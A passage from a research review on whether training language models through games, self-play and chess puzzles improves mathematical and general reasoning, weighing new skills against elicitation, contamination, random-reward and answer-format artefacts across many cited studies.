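| Spatial reasoning and tracking | 59.5 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 78.4 |

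The largest gains were in logic and in keeping track of changing situations, the skills that Li and colleagues say games exercise most. But the non-game material produced slightly larger gains in both, so the pattern isn't specific to games. That material included logic and spatial problems, which exercise the same skills.

The new games had their clearest advantage in mathematics. They raised the average score by 13.2 points, compared with 8.1 for the non-game material, even though 43 percent of that material was competition mathematics. Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM-4-9B showed similar leads of 7.2 and 5.8 points. On OlympiadBench, the largest of the mathematics tests with 675 questions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.6 after the games and 35.4 after the non-game material, a gap too large to attribute to the choice of questions.

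For Qwen3-4B-Base, SPIRAL's games had no such lead in mathematics. For Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM-4-9B, they beat the non-game material by 6.1 and 4.0 points, and the new games added less than 2 points more. Li and colleagues suggest that the new games helped Qwen3-4B-Base more than SPIRAL's did because many of them involve calculation, such as adding up cards or working out bonuses for sets of goods. If so, the kind of game matters more here than the number, and the games that helped most with mathematics were ones that already involved it. Training one model on the grid games and another on the card and trading games would test this. The non-game material may also have been weak practice for hard problems, because the researchers kept only the teacher's correct solutions, which would tend to remove the most difficult questions.

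Mistral-Nemo is the exception. Training on SPIRAL's three games lowered its average slightly, from 43.1 to 42.7, and its mathematics score from 16.1 to 12.3. The new games raised the average by 4.8 points, but non-game reasoning raised it by 10.6. On the science test GPQA, Mistral-Nemo fell from 32.2 to 16.9 after SPIRAL's games and to 20.1 after the new ones. Before training, it was by far the weakest of the four models at mathematics, so a model may already need some reasoning ability to benefit from examples of play, though one weak model is too few to establish this.

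### Combining games with mathematics practice

A developer would probably use games alongside other training. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, tested this with reinforcement learning on two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used mathematics problems and three very different games:

- In matrix games, the model sees a table of payoffs and makes a single choice. It succeeds if the choice fits a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.
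- Noughts and crosses requires planning over several turns.
- In Who's the Spy, three of four players get the same secret word and the fourth gets a related one. They take turns describing their words without saying them, then vote on who the odd one out is.

The table shows the MATH-500 score and the average score on four general tests, which cover academic knowledge (MMLU and MMLU-Pro), writing a sentence from given words (CommonGen) and understanding social situations (SocialIQA).

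| Practice | 1.5B, general | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 7B, general | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 17.2 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Mathematics | 38.3 | 43.2 | 52.5 | 58.4 |
| Matrix games | 33.9 | 19.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 |
| Noughts and crosses | 35.0 | 22.4 | 56.3 | 49.8 |
| Who's the Spy | 35.3 | 19.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| All four, mixed together | 38.5 | 35.8 | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| All four, one at a time | 40.8 | 31.8 | 57.4 | 57.8 |

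Two averages in this table differ from the published ones, which contain arithmetic errors. Lyu and colleagues report that adding games raised the 7B model's average from 42.00, after mathematics alone, to 57.39. But the four scores after mathematics alone average 52.5, so the gain was 4.9 points, about a third of what they report. The 1.5B model's average before training should be 21.7, not 27.1.

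Training the 7B model on any single game raised its general average by 0.6 to 2.9 points, while training it on mathematics lowered the average by 0.9. The best result, 57.4, is 4.0 points above the untrained model, and two thirds of that gain comes from CommonGen, which GPT-4o graded. The 1.5B model gained much more, but much of its gain probably came from learning how to present an answer. Its SocialIQA score rose from 28 to at least 60 after training on any single task.

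Adding games helped only when the model trained on one task at a time. With one, two and three games alongside mathematics, the 7B model then averaged 54.4, 56.2 and 57.4. When the tasks were mixed together, the averages were 51.0, 53.4 and 53.0, no better than before training. The two methods update the model's weights, θ, differently:

mixed: θ − η(g₁(θ) + g₂(θ))

one at a time: θ₁ = θ − ηg₁(θ), then θ₂ = θ₁ − ηg₂(θ₁)

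Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients, or directions of change, for tasks 1 and 2, and η is the step size. When the tasks are mixed, changes that help one can cancel those that help the other. When the model trains on one task at a time, the gradient for task 2 is calculated after the update for task 1, so it can take that update into account. Lyu and colleagues argue that this steers the model towards changes that suit both tasks. They don't measure that effect directly, and training on one task at a time also replaces one large update with several smaller ones, which could be enough to explain the benefit.

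Some combinations of games clearly lowered scores. Training on either matrix games or noughts and crosses slightly raised the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score, but training on both without any mathematics lowered it from 17.2 to about 10, however the two were combined. A drop this large on 500 questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

Transfer between the games could also be negative. After practising noughts and crosses, the 7B model improved from 40 to 78 percent at that game and from 40 to 57 at matrix games. By Hongler and Emil's measure, noughts and crosses had a transfer value of 17 ÷ 38, or 0.45, for matrix games. Practising matrix games improved the model from 40 to 64 percent at those games but lowered it from 40 to 23 at noughts and crosses, a transfer value of −0.71. The matrix games reward a single choice from a table, which may teach a model to stop looking ahead.

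### One hundred games at once

Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model on 100 games, the most in any of these studies. The games include puzzles, mazes, dungeon exploration, survival and simple arcade games, all drawn as grids of text characters. Training on them led to slightly higher scores on the 3,100 problems from *Reasoning Gym* than training on mathematics and programming did. Some of those problems are games, but the model also improved from 48.5 to 58.1 percent on the 23 kinds that are not, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer.

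The game-trained copy's lead over the mathematics-trained copy depended on the token limit. The mathematics-trained copy did better at about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, there was no clear difference at 16,000, and the game-trained copy did better only at 32,000. Even at 32,000, the mathematics-trained copy solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts (74.7 percent against 74.2), though that difference could be chance.

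Much of the improvement over the untrained model may come from finishing more answers within the token limit. At the highest limit, the untrained model ran out of tokens in 22.6 percent of its attempts and the game-trained copy in 6.5 percent. The share of unfinished answers fell by 16 points, while accuracy rose by 7.4 points. Mathematics and programming practice also reduced unfinished answers, so this reduction probably doesn't explain the differences between the three kinds of practice. Outside these problems, game training brought no clear gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the score went from 9.6 to 7.2 percent, and on a harder version it went from 8.0 to 8.9 percent.

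The games also had an advantage that has little to do with play, because they kept generating new situations while the mathematics copy repeated the same 100 problems. That copy's score on those problems rose quickly and then levelled off. A comparison with thousands of mathematics problems, or with a program that generates new ones, would be fairer. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also didn't train a version on 10 or 50 games, so their experiment can't show whether 100 games are better than a few.

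### Games compared with other generated problems

Stojanovski and colleagues trained copies of one model on different categories of generated problems, using the same kind of reinforcement learning and the same reward for correct formatting. Their results let us compare training on games with training on other problems a program can check, which SPIRAL's do not. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each category on which they tested both a copy trained on games and one trained on a different category.

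| Tested on | Before | Change after games | Change after other practice | Other practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | +21.8 | +29.1 | Algorithms |
| Geometry | 0.8 | +6.0 | +22.3 | Algorithms |
| Cognition | 11.6 | +13.1 | +13.3 | Logic |
| Graphs | 19.8 | +2.7 | +9.1 | Logic |
| ARC | 6.5 | −2.2 | −2.3 | Algebra |

Games did clearly worse in algebra, geometry and graphs, and about as well in the other two categories. This suggests that games are useful but not especially good practice. However, the model stopped improving at these games early, so they may have been too hard for it to learn much. We can also infer little about self-play from these results, because each game is a single question with one answer and no opponent.

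The kind of game may explain why results on ARC's visual-pattern puzzles differ so much between studies. Stojanovski and colleagues' game-trained model got slightly worse at these puzzles, while Creus Castanyer and colleagues' model improved from 38.2 to 52.9 percent with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The second model trained on 100 games, all of them grids of symbols like the ARC puzzles. The two studies also used different starting models, so the games may not be the only cause.

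What a model practices also matters outside games. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes models trained on artificial logic problems, some written in simple logics and others in more expressive ones, which can state more kinds of rules. All the models improved on ordinary reasoning tests, but those trained on the more expressive logics improved more, even when the problems needed the same number of reasoning steps or the training was equally long. The benefit Li and colleagues found from adding new families of games could therefore come from the wider range of rules to reason about, which logic problems can provide without an opponent or a winner.

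## Whether game training adds a skill or brings out an existing one

If games, logic problems and mathematics problems all raise reasoning scores by similar amounts, the games may not be the source of the ability the tests measure. The gains have three possible explanations, all of which could apply to a single training run.

When game training raises a model's mathematics score, the model may have learned a new skill through play, such as working through cases, and applied it to mathematics. The gain may instead come from elicitation, if the model could already reason that way and practice makes it do so more often. Or the gain may be an artefact, a higher score without better reasoning. For example, the model may learn to put its answer where the marking program looks for it, or to finish before the length limit. If its pretraining data contained test questions (contamination), training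 may also prompt it to recall them.

These explanations predict different results:

| Check | New skill | Elicitation | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same practice with random rewards | No gain | Some gain possible | Some gain likely |
| Freshly written test questions | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain from memorised answers disappears |
| Marking the same answers with a better program | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain from format disappears |
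| Many attempts at each question | Model solves questions it never solved before | Model solves much the same questions, more reliably | Model solves the same questions or fewer |

### Shared habits in poker and mathematics

The most direct evidence that a skill carries over comes from the reasoning traces of Liu and colleagues' game-trained model. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find recurring habits in 290 records of Kuhn poker games, mostly wins, and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems, and then to label the traces that contained them. The table gives the percentage of traces with each habit late in training.

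| Habit | Poker games | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases | 72 | 71 |
| Calculating expected values | 78 | 28 |
| Recognising patterns | 35 | 45 |

The similar percentages in the first row don't show that a habit transferred from poker to mathematics, although Liu and colleagues describe them as near-perfect transfer. Mathematical writing is full of case analysis, and the model's pretraining data included a great deal of it. If the untrained model already worked through cases in, say, 68 percent of its solutions, training would have added only three points. A more useful measure would compare the rise during game training with the rise in a model trained on something else.

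Even a large rise in case analysis could accompany higher mathematics scores without either causing the other. Reinforcement learning may make a model's answers more orderly in general, and orderly answers tend to contain more labelled cases and fewer mistakes.

The labels are also open to doubt. One instruction to GPT-4.1 was to find "the clearest examples of reasoning transfer", which encourages it to collect confirming examples. Liu and colleagues checked some labels by hand but do not report how often they agreed with them. Their example of improved case analysis is a three-part question about the early universe, in which the trained model headed its answers to the three separate parts "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3". Case analysis means dividing one problem into all its possibilities, as a poker player does when comparing a call with a fold.

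On several tests, training on noughts and crosses, which involves no expected values, had almost the same effect as training on poker. The model scored 75.6 on MATH-500 after noughts and crosses and 76.4 after poker, 42.6 and 42.4 on Minerva Math, and 57.7 on MMLU-Pro after either game. Most of poker's lead in the overall average came from AIME24 and AMC23, which have 70 questions between them. If each game taught its own skill, different games should improve different tests, so these results look more like a general effect of training.

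To test whether a particular habit causes the gain, researchers would have to change that habit and keep the rest of the training the same. They could train a second model on Kuhn poker with all the cards face up. The rules, answer format and opponent would stay the same, but players would no longer need to weigh probabilities. If this model improved less than the first on probability questions but as much on geometry, that would be good evidence that calculating expected values had carried over.

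### A theory of when a habit carries over

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of when training on one kind of problem helps with another. In their theory, a model answers a problem by choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to choose strategies that earned rewards. How much this preference carries over to a new problem depends on feature overlap, which is how similarly the model represents the new problem and the training problems internally. Two problems can overlap even if they look different to a reader.

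Overlap alone does not guarantee a gain. The central condition is that the strategies favoured by training must include some that work on the new problem. In the theory's idealised limit, after long training:

chance of choosing a valid strategy = P(favoured and valid) ÷ P(favoured)

Both probabilities on the right are the untrained model's probabilities for the new problem. Suppose that on a counting problem the untrained model works through cases 20 percent of the time, calculates expected values 10 percent of the time and uses algebra 70 percent of the time. Poker practice favours the first two strategies, and in the limit the model stops using algebra. If only case analysis can solve the problem, the chance of choosing a valid strategy rises from 20 percent to 20 ÷ 30, or about 67 percent. If only algebra works, the chance falls from 70 percent to zero. Real training stops well before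 this limit, so the changes should be smaller.

The theory can therefore explain negative transfer as well as gains. For example, the model got worse at noughts and crosses after practising matrix games, which required only a single choice from a table.

This theory assumes elicitation from the start: the model has a fixed set of strategies, and training changes only how often it uses them. A strategy with no chance of appearing before training still has none afterwards. The theory shows that elicitation could produce the observed mixture of gains and losses, but it can't rule out new skills. Cheng and colleagues also trained their models on mathematics and programming, so nobody has yet measured the overlap between poker and algebra.

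Their data do show a change in strategy. They had a Qwen model answer 240 questions, 16 times each before mathematics training and 16 times each after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the later answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 earlier answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the 16 later answers used binary search, a much faster method.

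The untrained model may already have used those strategies occasionally. If it used a strategy in 3 percent of its answers, the chance that the strategy would not appear in any of 16 answers would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61 percent.

### Gains from random rewards

If a model improves when its rewards contain no information, the rewards can't have taught it how to solve the problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on mathematics problems with randomly assigned rewards. According to the revised version of the paper, the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. In the first version, rewarding only the format of the answer added 13.8 points, and rewarding agreement with wrong answers added 24.1.

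Before the training, the model already had a useful method that it often applied, which was to write a short program and work out what it would print without running it. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that training with uninformative rewards increased the share of answers that used code from about 65 percent to over 90. Scores rose along with it. Changing the prompt could raise scores nearly as much without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same group, describes a meaningless prompt that raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

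Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a feature of many reinforcement learning methods that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token that starts at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent without reaching the limit, but can fall only to 72 percent. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so over many updates the limit favours tokens that were already likely. Liu and colleagues used the same 20 percent limit in their game runs, with two passes over each batch of games, so this bias could have affected their models too.

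*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and attributes the gains to the model's starting accuracy. An accurate model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards seldom reinforce a mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, treats the question as unresolved. It reports that random rewards brought little or no gain on Llama and OLMo models, and that the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

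### Memorised questions

A third explanation for the random-reward gains is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each question's text and asked them to continue it. The table shows the percentage of questions whose remaining text the model reproduced exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
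|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME24 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench questions, Qwen scored 2 percent and Llama 1 percent. Qwen most likely did better on MATH-500 because its pretraining text included that benchmark.

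Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, beyond the estimated best performance of the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the network. They copied the internal signals of a model trained with uninformative rewards into the untrained model, one layer at a time, and checked whether that model then gave the right answer. The results suggested that the model begins to retrieve a memorised answer in layers 18 to 20, and that later layers adapt to that signal. They could increase or reduce the use of memorised answers by strengthening or weakening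 certain units in layers 18 to 20.

Memorisation did not explain all of the improvement, however. The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and elicitation. They also found signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B like those in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but none in the Llama and OLMo models they tested. The Qwen3 finding matters for game training because several of the largest reported gains come from Qwen3 models.

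*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that random rewards can bring out an unused ability. The study tested two saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on newly generated school mathematics problems. One version was from the end of pretraining, and the other was from slightly later, after the start of mid-training, a stage that uses selected, higher-quality text. The researchers then trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

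When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version started at 13.5 percent and reached 80 percent in its best run. The earlier version started at 2.5 percent and never finished above 9.5 percent. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what the two models could already do. This result also counts against the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, because both models had the same number of mistakes reinforced by chance.

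The best run is unusual, though. The later version's average gain was only 4.5 points with these answers and 13.7 points with its own answers. This may be why Wu and colleagues saw no reliable improvement on new problems, since random rewards occasionally help a lot but usually do little.

Mao and colleagues also trained a later version of the model on prompts that had random tokens in place of questions. When the prompt told the model to solve a mathematics problem step by step, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 percent. Without that instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Training without solvable problems can therefore improve mathematics, as long as the prompt leads the model to reason in a useful way. A game prompt that asks for careful reasoning might do the same.

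### Better answers or better-marked answers

Some gains may come only from how answers are marked. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. When a multiple-choice question asked for someone's average speed, the untrained model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained one put B in a special answer box. Both were right, but a program that reads only the box would mark the first answer wrong.

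On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge test, a program that read only boxed answers measured a gain of 30.6 points. On the same responses, a program that read stated answers inside or outside the box measured 9.8 points, and one that also picked up letters elsewhere in the text measured 1 point. Across four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, 82 percent of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from answer format. The figure was 77 percent when language models read the responses instead of Lyu's program.

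The problem was much smaller on ordinary mathematics questions, where trained and untrained models both usually boxed their answers. Format also accounted for only about 2 percent of the gain in a model with 32 billion weights. The 82 percent figure therefore can't be used to correct other studies, but it is a reason to be cautious about gains on multiple-choice tests, particularly in small base models.

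Octothinker-8B-Base gained 18.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 11.7 on GPQA after game training in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but an average of only 5.7 on the six mathematics tests. MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are both multiple-choice, accounted for nearly half of its overall gain. Before training, it scored 22.1 percent on GPQA, slightly worse than guessing among the four options, which suggests that it may have failed to give answers in a readable form.

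Prompts can also make an untrained model look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, a standard set of markers around each message, considerably lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 base models. Some of the apparent gain from training came from the models getting used to these markers. Similarly, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4 on MATH-500 in Liu and colleagues' tests but 65.8 in *Stratagem*'s. That 7.6-point difference is larger than the 4.8 points the model gained there from training on Liu and colleagues' three games.

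Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argue in *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* that a trained model should at least outperform its untrained version prompted with a few worked examples. Liu and colleagues gave the Qwen3 base models such examples on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Worked examples show a model where to put its answer, so format probably explains less of the Qwen3 gains on these tests than of the gains in Lyu's study.

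### What many attempts can reveal

Pass@k helps separate elicitation from a new skill because it shows what a model can do occasionally as well as what it does reliably. Imagine a test of 100 questions. An untrained model always solves 40 of them, solves another 30 with a probability of 5 percent per attempt, and never solves the last 30. Three kinds of training could all raise its pass@1 to 55 percent:

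| Effect of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 70 |
| Chance on the 30 hard questions rises from 5 to 50 percent | 55 | 70 |
| Chance on the 30 unsolved questions rises from 0 to 45 percent | 55 | 100 |
| Half the hard questions become certain and the other half impossible | 55 | 55 |

The second row represents elicitation and the third a new skill. In the last row, the model has become more reliable but can solve fewer questions.

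Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained on mathematics and programming with their base models. The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with many. The base models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Six common reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model new ways of reasoning from its teacher model.

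Later work found exceptions. Cheng and colleagues report that on BoxNet, a task from *Reasoning Gym*, mathematics training raised a Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. They also cite *ProRL*, which found that much longer training increased the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems. Self-play also provides a kind of curriculum, because the opponent keeps improving.

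A higher pass@1024 does not prove that a skill is new. If training raises the chance of solving a question from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, pass@1024 for that question rises from about 10 percent to almost 100 percent. The model could already solve it, but so rarely that 1,024 attempts would usually all fail. The difference between adding a skill and eliciting one is partly a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any text some probability, and an ability that appears once in a billion attempts is missing for practical purposes.

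Guessing can also distort the results. On a four-option question like those in GPQA, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99 percent of the time, so scores at large k are uninformative. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Researchers using many attempts should therefore check the reasoning as well as the answer. Cheng and colleagues note that this check can change how the trained and untrained models compare.

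The closest pass@k evidence on self-play comes from programming. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examines the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model both sets programming problems and learns to solve them. Versions with three and seven billion weights were tested on programming and AIME questions. Self-play improved results when the model had few attempts at each question. With many attempts the base model did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly makes solutions the model could already produce more likely, and that it may preserve the model's range of solutions better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their system has no opposing player, so a competitive game could have a different effect.

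None of the self-play game studies reports pass@k for large k. Liu and colleagues could calculate pass@32 without new training because they already collected 32 answers to each AIME and AMC question.

### Which game results these objections reach

The table shows how far each study's design answers the three main artefact and elicitation objections.

| Study | Random rewards might work too | Model might remember the test | Gain might come from format |
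|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Partial answer: two fixed opponents lowered mathematics scores | Possible on MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME24 | Likely for part of the GPQA and MMLU-Pro gains |
| *Stratagem* | No random-reward control | Possible on the same tests | Possible on the same tests |
| Yuan and colleagues | No random-reward control | Little mathematics gain to explain | Likely on AQUA-RAT |
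| Xie and colleagues | Random moves did not improve mathematics | Unlikely to explain the gain over random moves | Format reward alone did not improve mathematics |
| Tong and colleagues | No control, but gains in three model families | Unknown | Possible |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | No random-reward control | Unlikely on generated problems | Finishing more answers may explain part of the gain |

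The contamination and random-reward results come mainly from Qwen models, which most of these studies use. But Liu and colleagues' 13.2-point gain on Minerva Math is unlikely to come from memorization, since even Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the benchmark's questions. Imitating game play had already produced 10.7 of those points, so much of the gain may reflect clearer or more complete reasoning rather than something specific to self-play.

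These objections may also apply to models from other families. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes the Octothinker models, which are Llama models mid-trained on mathematical text. Mao and colleagues found that OLMo-2 began to respond strongly to random rewards at this same stage of training. In Liu and colleagues' study, Octothinker gained 8 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2, as we would expect if game training mainly brought out mathematics that a model had already learned. But the two models also differ in other ways, including the post-training that only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had received.

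Liu and colleagues' fixed-opponent runs count against the simplest artefact explanation, but they don't replace a random-reward control, because coin-toss rewards would keep the updates strong however often the model lost. (Nor does the run against a random opponent, which collapsed.)

Xie and colleagues' random-move control is more convincing because it shows that their model responded to information about good moves. But the model could still have been using skills it already had, especially since the prompts contained mathematical hints.

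The most plausible explanation for the base models' mathematics gains in Liu and colleagues' study is that the games brought out an existing skill. Different games had similar effects, and Qwen3-4B-Base gained only half a point more from games followed by mathematics practice than from mathematics practice alone. If the games had taught a separate skill, they should have added more. This evidence is indirect, though, and doesn't rule out that the games also taught a small new skill.

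GameSmith differs because most of its gain came from imitating a stronger model (distillation), which Yue and colleagues found can add new ways of reasoning. But training on the stronger model's non-game text worked nearly as well, so any new skill may not have come from the games.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train several copies of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-2. OLMo's developers publish its training text, so researchers could search it for test questions. Each model would have four conditions, with at least five training runs in each of the first three:

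- self-play on Kuhn poker and noughts and crosses, with the real results as rewards
- the same games with a coin toss deciding who gets the reward, except that illegal moves still lose
- reinforcement learning on generated non-game puzzles, with the same amount of text and the same answer format
- no training, but worked examples in the test prompt

The test would use about 500 mathematics problems created after both models' training cutoffs. Answers would be free-form, with too many possible values for guessing to help. Two different programs would mark the same responses, and the length limit would be high enough for nearly all responses to finish.

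Every model would make 1,024 attempts at each problem, and people or a separate model would check the reasoning behind any rare successes. At 2,000 tokens per attempt, each trained copy would generate about a billion tokens. A smaller first version could use 100 problems.

The most important problems would be those that the untrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts. Its true chance of solving such a problem is probably below 0.3 percent per attempt. Some of these failures would be bad luck, so the researchers would need a second set of 1,024 attempts from the untrained model to compare it fairly with the trained one.

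If training on real game results let the model solve many of these problems at least 20 percent of the time, while the other conditions did not, this would be strong evidence that games had taught it something new. If pass@1 rose but the model could solve only the same problems as before, elicitation would be the better explanation. A similar gain from coin-toss rewards would mean that the model had learned little from winning and losing that mattered for mathematics. If the puzzles worked as well as the games, the benefit would come from reasoning practice in general, whether or not the skill was new.

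## What chess shows about the need for prior knowledge

Noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker are small enough that a model can often work out a good move by careful reasoning alone. Chess is much harder to work out this way, and good players depend on knowledge they already have, such as which arrangements of pieces allow a tactic and which endgames are winning. Chess therefore shows what happens when reinforcement learning trains a model to reason about a subject it has little knowledge of.

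### Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 19,200 positions from puzzles on the chess site Lichess. Each prompt gave the position in a standard one-line notation and listed the legal moves. The model wrote out its reasoning and then named a move.

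The researchers tried two kinds of reward. One gave 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The other used a separate chess network's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move, so a move that left a 67 percent chance earned 0.67. This network had learned from 15 billion moves rated by Stockfish and solved 95.4 percent of puzzles.

The graded reward usually worked better, and two of the three models failed completely with the all-or-nothing one. But even with the graded reward, the models levelled off at 25 to 30 percent of the test puzzles. A chess model with an Elo rating of 1800 solves 66.5 percent. (Elo ratings measure playing strength from results, and a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76 percent.)

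One published reasoning trace shows how little the models understood about chess. After training with the graded reward, Qwen2.5-7B could have taken an undefended rook with its queen. Instead, it wrote about White's "two queens and the rook", although White had one queen and no rooks, and then used the queen to take a pawn that two black pieces defended.

Hwang and colleagues next tested whether the models needed better examples of reasoning. They collected about 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama to imitate them before reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning became far more thorough, but their puzzle scores plateaued at about the same level as before, and Llama scored lower than it did without the traces.

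Two further tests suggest that the models lacked the necessary knowledge of chess. In the first, a model read a position and one to five moves and had to write down the resulting position. The base and instruction-trained versions of all three models scored 0.0 percent. In the second, a model chose the better of two moves. The instruction-trained versions scored between 52.0 and 53.7 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the base versions did worse.

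The score of zero probably understates the models' ability, because the notation also records details such as castling rights and move counts, so a model could place every piece correctly and still fail. But other results support the same conclusion. When Hwang and colleagues removed the list of legal moves from the prompt, the models learned nothing useful. The models also performed much worse when moves were written in a notation designed for computers instead of the usual one for human readers. The researchers suspect that the computer notation is rarer in pretraining text.

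### Teaching chess before reinforcement learning

If missing knowledge was the obstacle, teaching a model about chess first should help. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind SPIRAL, tried this with Qwen3-8B in *ChessArena*. They first trained the model on about 12,000 examples of chess discussions and exercises in reading positions. They then trained it to imitate about 21,000 analyses by stronger models, all ending in one of Stockfish's top three moves. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 56,000 positions, with most of the reward for choosing a top-three move.

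When the prompt listed the legal moves, the untrained model chose a top-three move 13.4 percent of the time, slightly less often than a player that moved at random. This rose to 23.4 percent after the two imitation stages and 40.2 percent after reinforcement learning. When the prompt did not list the legal moves, 9.8 percent of the untrained model's moves were legal, compared with 66.3 percent after the imitation stages and 87.6 percent after reinforcement learning. In a trial that skipped the chess discussions, the model could not produce any usable attempts in reinforcement learning.

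The trained model was still weak. It solved 10.5 percent of puzzles, compared with 74.6 percent for Maia-1100, a chess program that imitates amateur players. (The puzzles differ from those Hwang and colleagues used, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.)

General reasoning ability did not make up for this kind of weakness in larger models either. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, could identify the piece on a given square and list its legal moves almost perfectly, but it solved only 8.4 percent of puzzles. Some of its failures may have come from badly formatted answers, which were common in its games. OpenAI's o3 solved 55.6 percent.

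Liu, He and colleagues also tested the trained Qwen model on tasks other than chess. ZebraLogic puzzles require working out from clues who lives in which house, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and CruxEval tests the ability to predict what a short program will do.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ZebraLogic | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 73.3 |
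| Chess imitation | 30.4 | 15.4 | 27.5 | 68.0 |
| Chess imitation, then chess reinforcement learning | 48.0 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |
| Chess imitation, then mathematics reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 19.7 | 25.2 | 73.3 |
| Mathematics reinforcement learning alone | 28.0 | 21.3 | 25.2 | 77.5 |

Chess training raised the ZebraLogic score by 22.1 points. The gain was largest on medium-sized puzzles, where accuracy rose from 12.1 to 55.4 percent. Scores on the other tests changed little, and scores on two tests not shown in the table, one of programming and one of reading, fell by about 1.5 points each.

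The most useful control, in the fourth row, is a copy trained to imitate chess analyses and then trained on mathematics. It gained 16.5 points on ZebraLogic, so about three quarters of the improvement did not require reinforcement learning on chess. The remaining 5.6 points may be due to longer training, because the mathematics copy was trained on only 10,000 problems.

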